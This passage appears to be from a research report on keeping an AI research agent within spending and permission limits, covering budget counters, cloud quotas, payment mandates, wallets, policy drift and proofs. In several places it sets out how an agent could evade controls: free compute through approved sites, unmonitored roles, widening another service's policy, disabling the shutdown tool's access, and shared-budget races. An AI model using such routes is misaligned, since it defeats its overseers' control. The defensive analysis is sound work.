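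Their system therefore quarantines each new resource. It finds out from the provider what the resource can do and compares this with the task's limits, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it, but never the provider's credentials. The system checks later uses too. Because it counts active resources as well as money, it would refuse three of the four free workers. It also wouldn't treat a refund as proof that a resource was gone, since a provider might return the money and leave the credentials working.

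Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties for this design. In a test with software containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. But the proofs assume that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the system, and that the provider's information is authentic. They exclude hidden resources and social engineering. The information may also be hard to get. When Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from five sources, no single item contained everything the check needs.

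For the research agent, this would cover a free worker it orders through the laboratory's sign-up tool, but not one it orders through an unrestricted browser.

### Network limits, identity checks and monitoring

The laboratory can make the remaining routes much harder by restricting the agent's network. An agent that can't contact outside suppliers can't open accounts with them, use stolen keys on their services or collect income. The laboratory may even be able to prove that the network's settings leave no path to the internet, though that proof would cover the network and not the agent's policy.

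Many jobs also need some outside access, and a list of approved sites doesn't limit what the agent does on them. For example, a code-hosting site may offer free computing time for testing software. If the laboratory approves the site so that the agent can download code, the agent may also be able to obtain computing time there.

Part of the defence depends on suppliers' identity checks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes. Apple later published it. People had to step in five times, partly because Apple blocks automated responses to its two-factor login prompts.

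Such checks are less reliable when the customer is an agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, points out that the rules for identifying financial customers assume a human account holder. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, which would establish who operates an agent, what it may spend and who can stop it. These could make it harder for an agent to act without a responsible owner, but an agent could still use a supplier that doesn't require them. Qu and colleagues note that whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money without needing a verified identity, and that some sellers of AI and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency.

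Monitoring can catch activity that no rule covers, as the firewall did with ROME. But it usually catches the activity after it has happened, and the delay varies. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the agents' activity had started three days earlier. The thieves who used METR's key had weeks to use it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring that AISI added in response to the July incident.

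A monitor also has to distinguish between activities that look alike. Heavy use of a graphics processor could be cryptocurrency mining or the experiment that the laboratory ordered, and an agent connecting to a code-hosting site could be downloading files or gaining access to a free machine.

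## Can permissions cap an amount of money or computing time?

The laboratory can restrict its research agent to g-small machines, but it also wants the agent to spend no more than $500 a month. An access rule allows or blocks a single request, while a budget limits the combined cost of all requests.

In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule lets a user called John process a refund if the amount is under $500. A solver can prove that no refund of $500 or more will get through. But John, or an agent acting for him, can send 1,000 requests for $499 each. The rule allows all of them, and the shop pays out $499,000.

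Cedar, the AWS rule language used here, doesn't keep a record of earlier requests, so its rules can't add up amounts across them. AWS explains that identical requests always get the same decision, whatever the state of the system. The thousandth identical refund request therefore gets the same decision as the first.

An application can partly get around this by including the amount left in the budget with each request. A rule can then compare the amount requested with the amount left, and a solver can prove that the rule never allows a request for more than what is left. But the proof assumes that the amount left is correct, so the budget holds only if some other program keeps it correct.

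### A counter that every copy shares

That program needs a counter that the agent can't edit. All copies of the agent must share it, because ten copies with separate $500 limits could spend $5,000. The program must also check and update the counter in one indivisible step.

Suppose $100 is left and two copies of the agent each want to run a job costing $80. Without an indivisible step, this can happen:

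| Step | Amount left, according to the counter | True amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A reads the counter | $100 | $100 |
| Copy B reads the counter | $100 | $100 |
| A spends $80 and records $100 − $80 | $20 | $20 |
| B spends $80 and records $100 − $80 | $20 | −$60 |

Both copies followed the rule, but the agent is $60 over budget, and the counter still shows $20 left. If the program locks the counter while A checks and updates it, B reads $20 and has to stop.

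*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending in 21 software frameworks. The catalogue includes 11 reports of this kind of race between agents that share a budget. When Khan reproduced the race, agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and in none with a properly locked counter. A four-line counter was enough to stop a single agent from overspending. The cases come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common overspending is.

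Locking the counter isn't enough if the money goes to an outside supplier, because the laboratory's program can't update its counter and the supplier's records in a single step. Updating the counter first is safer, because a crash before the spending then only loses the agent some of its allowance. If the program spent first, a crash before the update would leave the spending missing from the counter.

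Before starting an operation, *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, reserves the most that the operation could use, then records the actual use afterwards. It releases the reservation if it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full amount. It also charges every amount to all the processes above the one that acted, as KeyKOS did with its meters.

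### Quotas, billing alerts and prepaid balances

Cloud customers usually rely on controls that their provider already offers. These differ in what they limit and in how quickly they act.

| Control | What it limits | When it acts | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on machines | The number running at once | Before a launch | The permitted machines run all month |
| Billing alert | Nothing by itself | Hours after the spending | Costs rise until somebody responds |
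| Alert that triggers a ban on new resources | Later launches | Hours after the spending | Machines already running keep costing money |
| Prepaid balance | Total payments to one supplier | Before each use, if the supplier deducts at once | The supplier tops up the balance automatically or lets it go negative |

A quota is a hard limit if the provider refuses every launch that would exceed it. The laboratory also has to stop the agent from requesting a higher quota. If the provider sets a separate quota for each region, the laboratory must add them up to find the total limit or restrict the agent to one region.

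Spending can exceed a budget set in AWS's billing system. AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before it notifies the customer. Customers can have AWS respond automatically, for example by applying a policy that stops them from creating new resources. That policy wouldn't switch off the agent's four machines, so the laboratory would also need a way to shut them down.

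A prepaid balance can work like the locked counter, with the supplier keeping the total. Khan mentions payment providers, such as ATXP, that reject an agent's requests once its wallet is empty. The balance limits spending only with that supplier, and only while automatic top-ups are off.

### How far a late limit can overshoot

Suppose a system stops all spending, but only after a delay. Let *B* be the budget, *r* the fastest rate at which the agent can spend, and *d* the longest delay between reaching the budget and stopping. The agent has spent *B* when the delay begins and can spend at most *r* × *d* before it ends, so

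total ≤ *B* + *r* × *d*

Suppose the budget is $500, the delay is 12 hours, and four machines cost $30 an hour each. Spending runs at $120 an hour, so the total can reach $500 + (12 × $120) = $1,940. With 100 machines, it can reach $36,500.

The delay may be longer than twelve hours, because AWS also takes time to turn usage into charges. Tools that process AWS's figures can add further delay. Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind* says that the latest full day of costs in CloudHealth, Broadcom's cost-management product, is from two days earlier. A 48-hour delay raises the worst case to $6,260 for four machines and $144,500 for 100.

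The laboratory could try to compensate by setting the threshold at *B* − *r* × *d*. For a single machine and a 12-hour delay, that is $500 − $360 = $140, which works, though it may stop the agent long before it has spent its allowance. For four machines the result is −$940, so no threshold is low enough, because the agent can spend the whole $500 before the first update arrives.

Permissions contribute to this bound by limiting the spending rate, *r*. The implication check shows that the agent can launch only g-small machines, which fixes the price per machine, and the quota caps the number of machines. If either is missing, *r* has no known maximum and the formula gives no limit.

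The formula also works only if charges build up gradually. If the agent can commit to a year of machine time in one request, it can overshoot by the price of that commitment, however short the delay. The laboratory should deny such purchases or add the price of the largest possible one to the total.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Agents also buy things from companies that don't use the laboratory's cloud account. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, lets a customer sign a mandate, which states what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) compares these mandates to the signed, expiring tokens that many websites use to grant access.

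AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while the customer is away:

1. The customer approves an "open" mandate on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate sets conditions, such as permitted sellers and a maximum price, and names the agent's cryptographic key.
2. The agent chooses a purchase, and the merchant signs its details.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase.
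4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks both mandates against the conditions and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant makes similar checks on the purchase, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes both kinds of limit. An "amount range" applies to one payment, like the refund rule. A "budget" applies to all payments under the mandate, and whoever verifies it must keep a running total of approved amounts, because a valid signature doesn't show how much has already been approved. If a mandate allows payment methods from two providers, each provider may see only part of the spending unless they share a running total.

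The protection against simultaneous purchases is weaker than the budget rule suggests. Under AP2, a shopping agent must not sign a mandate that overlaps an earlier one until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one was rejected. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but don't have to. The documentation makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which is the language model, responsible for avoiding overlaps, even though the same documentation treats every model as a potential attacker. This may be a drafting slip, because the implementation notes suggest that ordinary code should check each mandate before signing it.

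Units are another possible source of error. AP2 gives payment amounts and the amount range in cents but doesn't state a unit for the budget. Its example of a budget is 1000.00. A laboratory that enters 50000, meaning $500 in cents, could get a $50,000 budget if the verifier treats the figure as dollars.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and demonstrated attacks covering the eight they rated most serious. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. They rated the reuse of a mandate as a medium threat, but it scores higher when several agents can use the same authorisation at once. Their security analysis does not prove that the running total holds.

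Their main conclusion is that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker can mislead the agent before it signs. This matters a great deal to a shopper but less for a spending cap, since a correctly enforced budget limits the loss even if the agent makes only bad purchases. The user still has to choose sensible conditions, and the merchant has to describe and deliver the goods honestly. As Zhu and Wang point out, passing an AP2 check is also separate from deciding what the purchased resource may do.

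### Company cards for agents

In a simpler arrangement, Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate give agents corporate cards for paying suppliers, booking travel and buying supplies, the payments news site PYMNTS reports in *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), Mercury's card gives an agent its own payment details so that it needn't borrow a person's. Some banks discourage such borrowing. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with card details customers gave them.

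If the agent has a separate card, the card issuer keeps a separate total that the agent can't change. The cards range from single-use cards to cards with a recurring budget. If the laboratory issues five single-use cards of $100 each, the agent can't charge more than $500 to them. This holds only if the issuer enforces each limit on the final charge, which can differ from the amount the merchant first asked the issuer to approve.

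PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within its card limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, the laboratory might approve $500 for data, and the agent might spend it on servers.

A card limit also restricts payments rather than bills. If the agent runs up a $1,940 bill with a cloud provider that charges at the end of the month, a card with a $500 limit will decline the payment, but the laboratory will still owe the money.

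### Wallets that enforce a limit in code

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Transactions take effect one at a time, and each either completes or changes nothing. A wallet built as a smart contract can therefore check a running total, update it and send the money in one indivisible step, which rules out the race between copies of the agent.

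The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a contract of this kind that caps spending in each fixed period of 365 days, and found no problems of high or medium severity. With fixed periods, even if the contract works correctly, an agent limited to $500 per calendar month could spend $500 just before midnight on the last day and another $500 just after. A limit on any 30 consecutive days would prevent this, but the contract would have to store the date of each payment.

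Companies have formally verified parts of some wallets, though not necessarily the spending limit. Certora's *Coinbase Wallet* (2024) reports a proof that five files of Coinbase's smart wallet follow Certora's written rules. None of these files is the contract for Spend Permissions, Coinbase's system for giving an app a spending allowance. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* found two critical flaws in how that system handled signatures, which could have let an attacker drain wallets. A customer told only that the wallet was "formally verified" might have assumed the proof covered the allowance too.

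Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) describes a larger project that combined formal verification with a manual audit of over 40 contracts. Certora cautions that its proofs cover only the cases in the written specification. Xu reports in *Not All Move Specifications Are Created Equal* that developers on the formally verified Diem payment network held three different views of what a specification was for, which can leave gaps between the parts they verify. For a spending limit, the customer therefore needs to see the exact statement that was proved, including how it defines spending.

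### What counts towards the limit

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a wallet that limits how much each balance can change in a transaction. Before the transaction is signed, a program called a guard simulates it and works out the limits. An SMT solver proves that any outcome within those limits satisfies the owner's policy, for every price within 0.5% of the current one. The wallet then carries out the transaction and checks the balances in one step, and cancels the whole transaction if any change falls outside its limits.

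The second check is necessary because prices and contracts can change after the simulation. In tests with 140 harmful scenarios, the full system prevented 131, while a version that only simulated transactions before signing prevented 81. The full system let through 117 of 120 harmless transactions. Ghosh designed the scenarios, so these rates may not apply to other attacks.

The nine failures resemble the $499 refunds. An attacker's exchange paid 98.5% of the fair price, and the agent traded there 20 or 30 times. Each trade stayed within the 3% loss that the policy allowed. Only the $5,000 budget for the whole session limited the damage, which was at most $4,760.

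That budget limits losses, not spending. Payments to approved recipients don't count towards it and have their own caps. An agent that exchanges dollars for another currency at a fair price has lost nothing, so it uses none of the budget. Such a budget suits an owner worried about theft, but the laboratory would need a rule that counts every outgoing payment.

An early version also counted payments wrongly, crediting the amount the agent meant to pay even though some tokens divert part of each transfer to their owner as a fee. An attacker could have taken money this way without the guard recording a loss. An independent audit found the flaw, and Ghosh changed the rule to credit only what the recipient gets.

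### Money that is used up when spent

The budgets described so far are numbers in a counter. Another approach makes the budget itself a capability, so that holding it gives the right to spend and spending uses it up. Banknotes work this way. A person who hands $80 to a helper no longer has it, and nobody has to check a shared total.

A computer program can normally copy a number, so an agent with a $100 budget could pass the value "100" to each of two helpers. Some programming languages can prevent this. Khan wrote a budget library in Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that uses certain values again after giving them away, so code that copies a budget or spends it twice never runs. A correctly locked counter is just as effective, but a programmer can forget the lock, a mistake the library rules out.

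The compiler guarantees only that the program never duplicates a budget. The library still compares dollar amounts at runtime, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program always respects the cap. The budget doesn't limit an agent that can run its own code outside the program or get another way to pay.

*Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents, follows the same principle when one agent hands work to another. It subtracts the helper's allowance from the parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. AgentCap's rule for delegated calls omits this step. But an early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts. A parent with $500 could give a helper −$500, leaving itself with $500 − (−$500) = $1,000. That version also ignored a dollar budget once it had run out. The developers fixed both errors in the next release.

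*Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes between declared and enforced bounds. It has developers state the maximum number of attempts in a settings file, so whoever pays for a run can work out in advance the most it could do. This declared bound is enforced only if the software blocks any attempts beyond that number.

### Which totals can be proved

A program that reserves money before spending it has a simple invariant:

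spent + reserved ≤ *B*

The program may reserve an amount *m* only if *m* isn't negative and the total of "reserved" and "spent" stays within *B*. When the final charge *a* arrives, the program removes *m* from "reserved" and adds *a* to "spent". If *a* is no more than *m*, the total can't rise, so the invariant holds after any number of purchases, in any order, regardless of the agent's goals.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to agents more generally. Before each tool use, an agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract, and a program called the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit up to €2,000, including fees. After a €900 booking, it can't prove that a €1,200 booking is within the budget, because the total would be €2,100. But it can divide the €2,000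 among bookings as it likes, without a separate limit on each.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout, even for a hostile agent, and they formalised the framework in Lean. They assume that the Airlock's software works, the agent has no other way to act, and the tool descriptions are accurate. The proof so far covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't show how several agents could share a budget.

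In all these designs, the proof depends on knowing the most that a purchase can cost. That maximum is hard to determine even for calls to a language model. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost to be safe. A more exact method reserves about the right amount but adds one or two seconds to each call. Neither method guarantees a cap for models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the limit on a model's output doesn't cover that reasoning. The library also relies on the provider to report its charges truthfully.

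A rented machine has no maximum cost until somebody decides when to switch it off. The laboratory can solve this by having its launch tool rent machines an hour at a time. The tool reserves $30 before starting a machine, and shuts it down after an hour unless it can reserve another $30. The $500 then pays for 16 machine-hours, or $480, however many copies of the agent share them. A proof about the tool's code can establish the 16-hour limit without assuming anything about the actual price. The dollar limit also depends on the price not rising and the shutdown working.

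Some charges, such as those for stored files and data transfers, continue or arrive after the machine has stopped. The remaining $20 might cover them, but only if the tool also limits how much the agent can store and send, and deletes any files left at the end of the month.

Refunds can break the invariant if the program adds the money back too early. Suppose the agent buys something for $400, cancels it, and gets its allowance back at once. It spends another $400, and then the first seller refuses the refund, so the agent has spent $800. The program should restore the allowance only when the money has arrived and the seller can't take it back. Even then, the invariant limits only net spending, so an agent that keeps buying and returning things can use far more than $500 worth of them over a month.

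Debt is the hardest case. If the agent takes out a $50 monthly subscription, a counter that records payments shows $50, although the laboratory may owe $600 over a year. The counter has to include the whole commitment when the agent makes it, and reject any commitment with no maximum. It can do this only for agreements that go through the laboratory's tools. If the agent accepts a supplier's terms on an outside website and agrees to pay later, the counter doesn't include the debt until the bill arrives.

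## Why can a proved limit stop being true?

A proof that the research agent can't launch a g-medium applies only to the versions of the policies that the solver read. The laboratory may then run the agent for months while people edit policies, AWS adds services and suppliers update their tools. Policy drift is the growing gap between the checked configuration and the one now in force.

Drift has four main causes. The first is that someone may edit the laboratory's own policies. The other three leave the text of those policies unchanged: a wildcard may come to cover something new, the provider may change what an action does or revise a policy it maintains, or a tool may keep its name but behave differently.

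### Someone edits a policy

Many companies describe their cloud resources in text files and use a program such as Terraform to create whatever the files list. Reviewers and solvers can check those files, but engineers don't always make their changes there. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) explains why, based on interviews at a major cloud provider. In an emergency, engineers fix the live system directly. When they tune performance, using a dashboard is easier than writing and deploying code for every trial. If nobody copies the change back, the files no longer describe the live system. *RIVA* (2026) adds that automatic scaling and inconsistencies in the provider's interface can also make the files and the live system differ, even when nobody has edited either.

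These are typical situations, not specific recorded incidents. For example, a colleague fixing a failed experiment at night might give the research agent's role a policy that allows every machine type, then forget to remove it. The protected boundary described earlier would still cap the role's permissions, because the agent can't change it. However, the colleague may be an administrator who can remove the boundary too.

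### A wildcard covers something new

Google's access keys are a well-documented case. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps weren't secret and could appear in the code of a public web page. By default, a new key worked for every service the customer had switched on in the same project. Then Google released an interface to its Gemini AI models. If anyone on a team switched Gemini on in that project, the team's old Maps key worked for Gemini too, so a stranger could copy the key from the web page and use the models at the team's expense.

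In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports finding 2,863 such keys in a November 2025 copy of the public web. Leon works for Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked keys. One key had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed. Google first said the behaviour was intended but reclassified it as a bug a week later. Google says the Gemini interface stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer reports charges of about $19,000 on a Maps key created in 2018.

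The research agent's limit can fail in a similar way. If its policy allows "g-*" and denies only g-medium and g-large, the agent may launch a new type such as g-huge as soon as the provider sells it, though nobody has edited the policy. Before then, a colleague who tried all three existing types would have found that AWS allowed only g-small. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances are now generally available* (2026) announced one new family in January, and *Amazon EC2 G7 instances are now generally available* (2026) announced another in June. Both offer up to eight graphics processors, and a rule allowing every type that starts with "g" would have covered them immediately.

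The implication check catches new machine types in advance, but it may miss a new action if the limit itself is too broad. The laboratory's written limit allows launches of g-small and every action that isn't a launch. Suppose the agent's policy denies launches of any type except g-small but allows every other action in the machine service, so that the agent can stop, restart and list machines. The check succeeds. The provider then adds an action called "launch-group", which starts several machines with one request.

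| Request | Does the agent's policy allow it? | Does the written limit allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| launch, g-small | Yes | Yes |
| launch, g-large | No | No |
| launch-group, g-large | Yes | Yes |

The agent can now get a g-large, yet the check still succeeds because the policy allows nothing that the limit forbids. The proof is valid, but the limit no longer rules out everything the laboratory intended it to. If the limit had listed the permitted actions by name, the solver would have rejected the policy on the first day, perhaps with an invented action name as the counterexample.

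AWS often adds new actions. In its *Oct Recap* (2025), the vendor Sonrai Security listed new permissions it considered sensitive in six AWS services in a single month.

### The provider changes an action or a policy

AWS writes and maintains some policies that customers can attach to their own users and roles. When AWS updates one of these policies, the change applies to every user and role it is attached to. AWS says this is most likely to happen when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one. If the agent's role has such a policy, the agent's permissions could grow without anyone at the laboratory doing anything.

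AWS also maintains policies for its own systems. For about eight and a half hours, starting late on 21 December 2021, the policy for its automated support systems included permission to read files in customers' storage. AWS (2021) said it had added the permission by mistake and had removed it. It also said nobody could have used the permission, because the support systems had no way to read the files. AWS later added 146 permissions to the same policy in one update.

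A provider can also change how it interprets existing policy text. AWS used to let a program using a role start a new session of the same role, even if the role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role, didn't include the role itself. According to *Announcing an update to IAM role trust policy behavior*, AWS began removing this exception automatically on 30 June 2023, taking account of how each role had been used. In April 2024, AWS was still publishing ways to find roles that relied on the old behaviour. So for a time, the same policy text could have different effects on different roles.

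This change narrowed access, so it couldn't make a proved upper limit false, although it could stop a program from working. A change that widened access could invalidate proofs based on the old rule, and the solver wouldn't detect the problem until someone updated its model of AWS.

### A tool keeps its name but changes its behaviour

The gateway's rules can check a tool's name and the arguments in a call, but not whether the code behind that name has changed. The code changed in this way in postmark-mcp, an email-sending tool that impersonated the company Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the tool's maker built up trust over 15 versions, then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded the package as malicious on 26 September 2025. A rule that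 allowed an agent to send email through this tool would have continued to allow it after the change.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. These include 370 servers, or 4.2% of the 8,900, that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the figures leave out changes in what the tools do.

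*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a lower figure from a study by Bharti, which followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Kraishan's percentages exclude servers with a single version. When those are included, about 15% of the servers in Kraishan's data had their descriptions rewritten over up to eleven months, which is closer to Bharti's result. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) finds that rechecking only the most active servers misses changes elsewhere.

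Kraishan advises users to record a server's address and a fingerprint of its code when they first install it, and to investigate if either later changes. This check would have exposed the new version of postmark-mcp, but it is less useful for a tool that relies on a remote service. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days and found that the responses of seven tools had drifted, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. Some drift is harmless. For example, one of the seven tools reports current conditions, which are expected to change.

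If the code of the laboratory's launch tool changed, the tool's AWS role would still limit it to g-small. But an outside supplier's tool runs with the supplier's permissions, so after an update it could start offering the agent rented machines, and the laboratory's AWS policies wouldn't apply.

### How much unneeded access policies contain

Drift is harder to spot in a policy that already grants too much. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured excess permissions in 789 serverless applications, whose developers run short pieces of code on AWS without managing the machines. Their program used each application's source code to identify the AWS operations it used, then compared the permissions it needed with those its developers had granted.

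They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median number of permissions granted was nine, and the median number needed was one. Wildcards for actions appeared in 23.3%, and ten applications allowed every action on every AWS service. In 18.8% of the applications, the unneeded permissions included some that an attacker could use to escalate privileges.

The applications came from public code repositories and all used the same development framework, so the results may differ for companies' live accounts. They also show excess permissions at one moment but not how the excess arose. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that a well-written policy can become too broad if the provider later introduces finer permissions and the policy's owner never adopts them.

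### Checking each edit before it takes effect

The comparison method described earlier can check an edit before it takes effect. AWS offers this as a paid service. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, a customer can compare an edited policy with a reference policy, such as the previous version. In the rare cases where the service can't fully determine the answer, it fails the edit.

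Permissions can gradually widen when each version of a policy is compared only with the one before it. If no version may be wider than the last, permissions can only shrink, and eventually the agent's work will need a permission it doesn't have. A reviewer then approves an exception, and the wider policy becomes the reference for the next comparison. After a dozen reasonable exceptions, the policy may allow far more than anyone would have approved at once. Comparing every version with the same fixed limit prevents this.

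The service analyses only the policies it receives. AWS explains that the service can't determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. An edit to another policy could also remove a denial that the agent's limit depended on, so the laboratory needs to check the combined policies, as Barnett and colleagues' tool does.

Such checks normally run only when someone edits a policy. The laboratory therefore also has to repeat its proofs when AWS adds actions or revises an AWS managed policy, and review a tool again when its supplier changes it.

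### Listing actions and letting grants expire

Microsoft's *Create or update Azure custom roles using the Azure portal* warns that a wildcard includes matching permissions that Microsoft adds later, and recommends listing actions explicitly. Customers can exclude named actions from a wildcard, but a new action won't be among the exclusions. If they list actions instead, someone has to add each one that the agent turns out to need. Listing actions also doesn't help if the provider changes what a listed action does.

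Expiry dates limit how long an outdated grant can cause trouble. The laboratory could grant the agent's permissions for a week at a time and repeat the proofs before each renewal. A wildcard that started to cover a new action would then go unchecked for at most a week. Automatic renewal without a new check would lose this benefit. Expiry doesn't remove what the agent has already obtained, such as a running machine.

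Google also began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

### The gap between scans

A scan compares the live configuration with its written definition or with a limit. It can find edits that bypassed earlier checks, but only after they have taken effect.

Suppose the laboratory scans its account every midnight. At 1 a.m. a colleague removes the boundary from the agent's role to fix a fault, then restores it at 5 a.m. The scans before and after both find the boundary in place, but between 1 and 5 a.m. the agent may have created another role without a boundary, and that role still exists. The scan therefore has to examine every role in the account, not just the one the agent started with. A daily scan could also have missed AWS's mistake with its support policy, which lasted less than nine hours.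 More frequent scans shorten the gap, but an agent can create a role in seconds.

Scans can also produce more alerts than people can read. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a program that sorts changes by severity, using more than 150 collections of AWS resources managed with Terraform. Filtering out the less serious changes reduced alerts by 73% and kept 94% of those relevant to security. This makes the scans more practical, but the 6% that were filtered out could include the change that lets the agent exceed its limit.

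Checking changes beforehand closes the gap only if every change goes through the check. AWS offers such checks for new and updated resources, but according to AWS's *Proactive controls*, they run only when someone uses CloudFormation. They may not cover changes made through AWS's website, its programming interfaces or another tool such as Terraform. An engineer who uses the website to fix an emergency could therefore bypass the check.

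The laboratory can make AWS enforce the route by giving only the checking pipeline permission to edit policies. AWS then refuses edits from anyone else, including most administrators. The pipeline has to apply exactly the version it checked, because otherwise someone could alter the text after the check and before it is applied. Most organisations also keep an emergency login that can override everything, so the laboratory would need to repeat its proofs after each use. None of this covers changes by AWS or a tool's supplier, because those don't go through the laboratory's pipeline.

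### Limits that local administrators can't edit

A central team can set limits that administrators of individual accounts can't change. AWS offers service control policies, described earlier, and declarative policies, which fix a setting inside the service itself. AWS's *Declarative policies* and Native's *AWS Declarative Policies vs SCPs*, a security vendor's page, describe these differences:

| | Service control policy | Declarative policy |
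|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to roles that AWS services use? | No | Yes |
| Does it apply to the account that manages the organisation? | No | Yes |
| Does it cover new operations? | Only if its rules address them | Yes, for the settings it controls |
| What can it control? | Actions in almost every service | A small number of settings |

A service control policy that only denies unapproved launches by name would miss launch-group, while one that allows only listed actions would block it. Declarative policies avoid this problem, but they have no setting for machine type. They can block connections between the laboratory's networks and the public internet, which would help stop the agent from reaching outside suppliers.

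Either kind of limit would prevent the night-time colleague from loosening the rules it covers. The central team can still edit the limit, so the proof still depends on people, though fewer of them.

### When agents write or repair policies

Developers are building agents that deal with drift. *RIVA* uses language models to detect it, and *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* uses them to copy changes from the live system back into the written files. Automating the copying saves tedious work, but it can make a mistake permanent. If the colleague's temporary policy is still in place, an agent could copy it into the files, and later scans would find no difference between the files and the live system.

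Agents may also write new policies or repair old ones. The laboratory can let them do so safely if a solver proves that each change is no wider than a limit the agent can't alter:

effective permissions after the change ⇒ *L*

where *L* stays fixed. The laboratory then doesn't need to trust the agent or understand its reasons. AWS already supports part of this arrangement. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass such checks and inspect the rest more closely. Barnett and colleagues also mention an AWS tool that can modify a policy to remove unwanted access, with a proof that the repair is sound.

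The agent must not be able to change *L*, the solver, or the pipeline that applies approved changes. The check must also cover every program that can act for the agent. Otherwise the agent could widen the build service's policy instead of its own.

An upper limit on permissions doesn't prevent harmful reductions. Suppose the agent edits a policy so that the laboratory's shutdown tool can no longer stop the agent's machines. The new policy passes the check because it allows less than before. A harmful reduction could also happen by accident. In an example from AWS, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones, and the new rules prevent people from seeing their own private photos. The laboratory therefore also needs a lower limit, like AutoCedar's "floors", for the permissions that people and programs need to supervise the agent.

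Sometimes the agent's work will require more than *L* allows, and a person has to decide whether to raise *L*. The agent may give a good reason, such as an experiment that needs a g-medium machine for one afternoon. But if the person raises *L*, the solver will accept every later policy within the new limit, including one that lets the agent keep the machine all year. A separate grant that expires that evening would meet the need without changing *L*, though someone would still have to shut the machine down.

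## How tight can a limit be while the agent still does its work?

A solver can prove that the research agent's policies stay within the laboratory's limit, but someone has to choose that limit. A correct proof gives little protection if the limit is too loose, while a limit that is too tight prevents the agent from finishing its work.

A developer can work out from an ordinary program's code which permissions it needs, but the permissions an agent needs depend on its task, and the person who sets that task may know nothing about security.

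In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The tightest policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could erase everything the agent has read and create a new policy, which is safe but loses useful context. If it keeps the context, it must choose new permissions while the model is reading text from outsiders, which may contain malicious instructions.

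### Granting too much and granting too little

Let *G* be the set of permissions an agent has and *N*(*t*) the set that task *t* needs. A limit can be wrong in two ways:

granted too much = *G* − *N*(*t*)
granted too little = *N*(*t*) − *G*

where the minus sign removes the members of the second set from the first. An agent that misbehaves can use any of the excess permissions, while a missing permission can stop the task. A fixed *G* that never grants too little must cover the needs of every task, so it grants too much for almost all of them.

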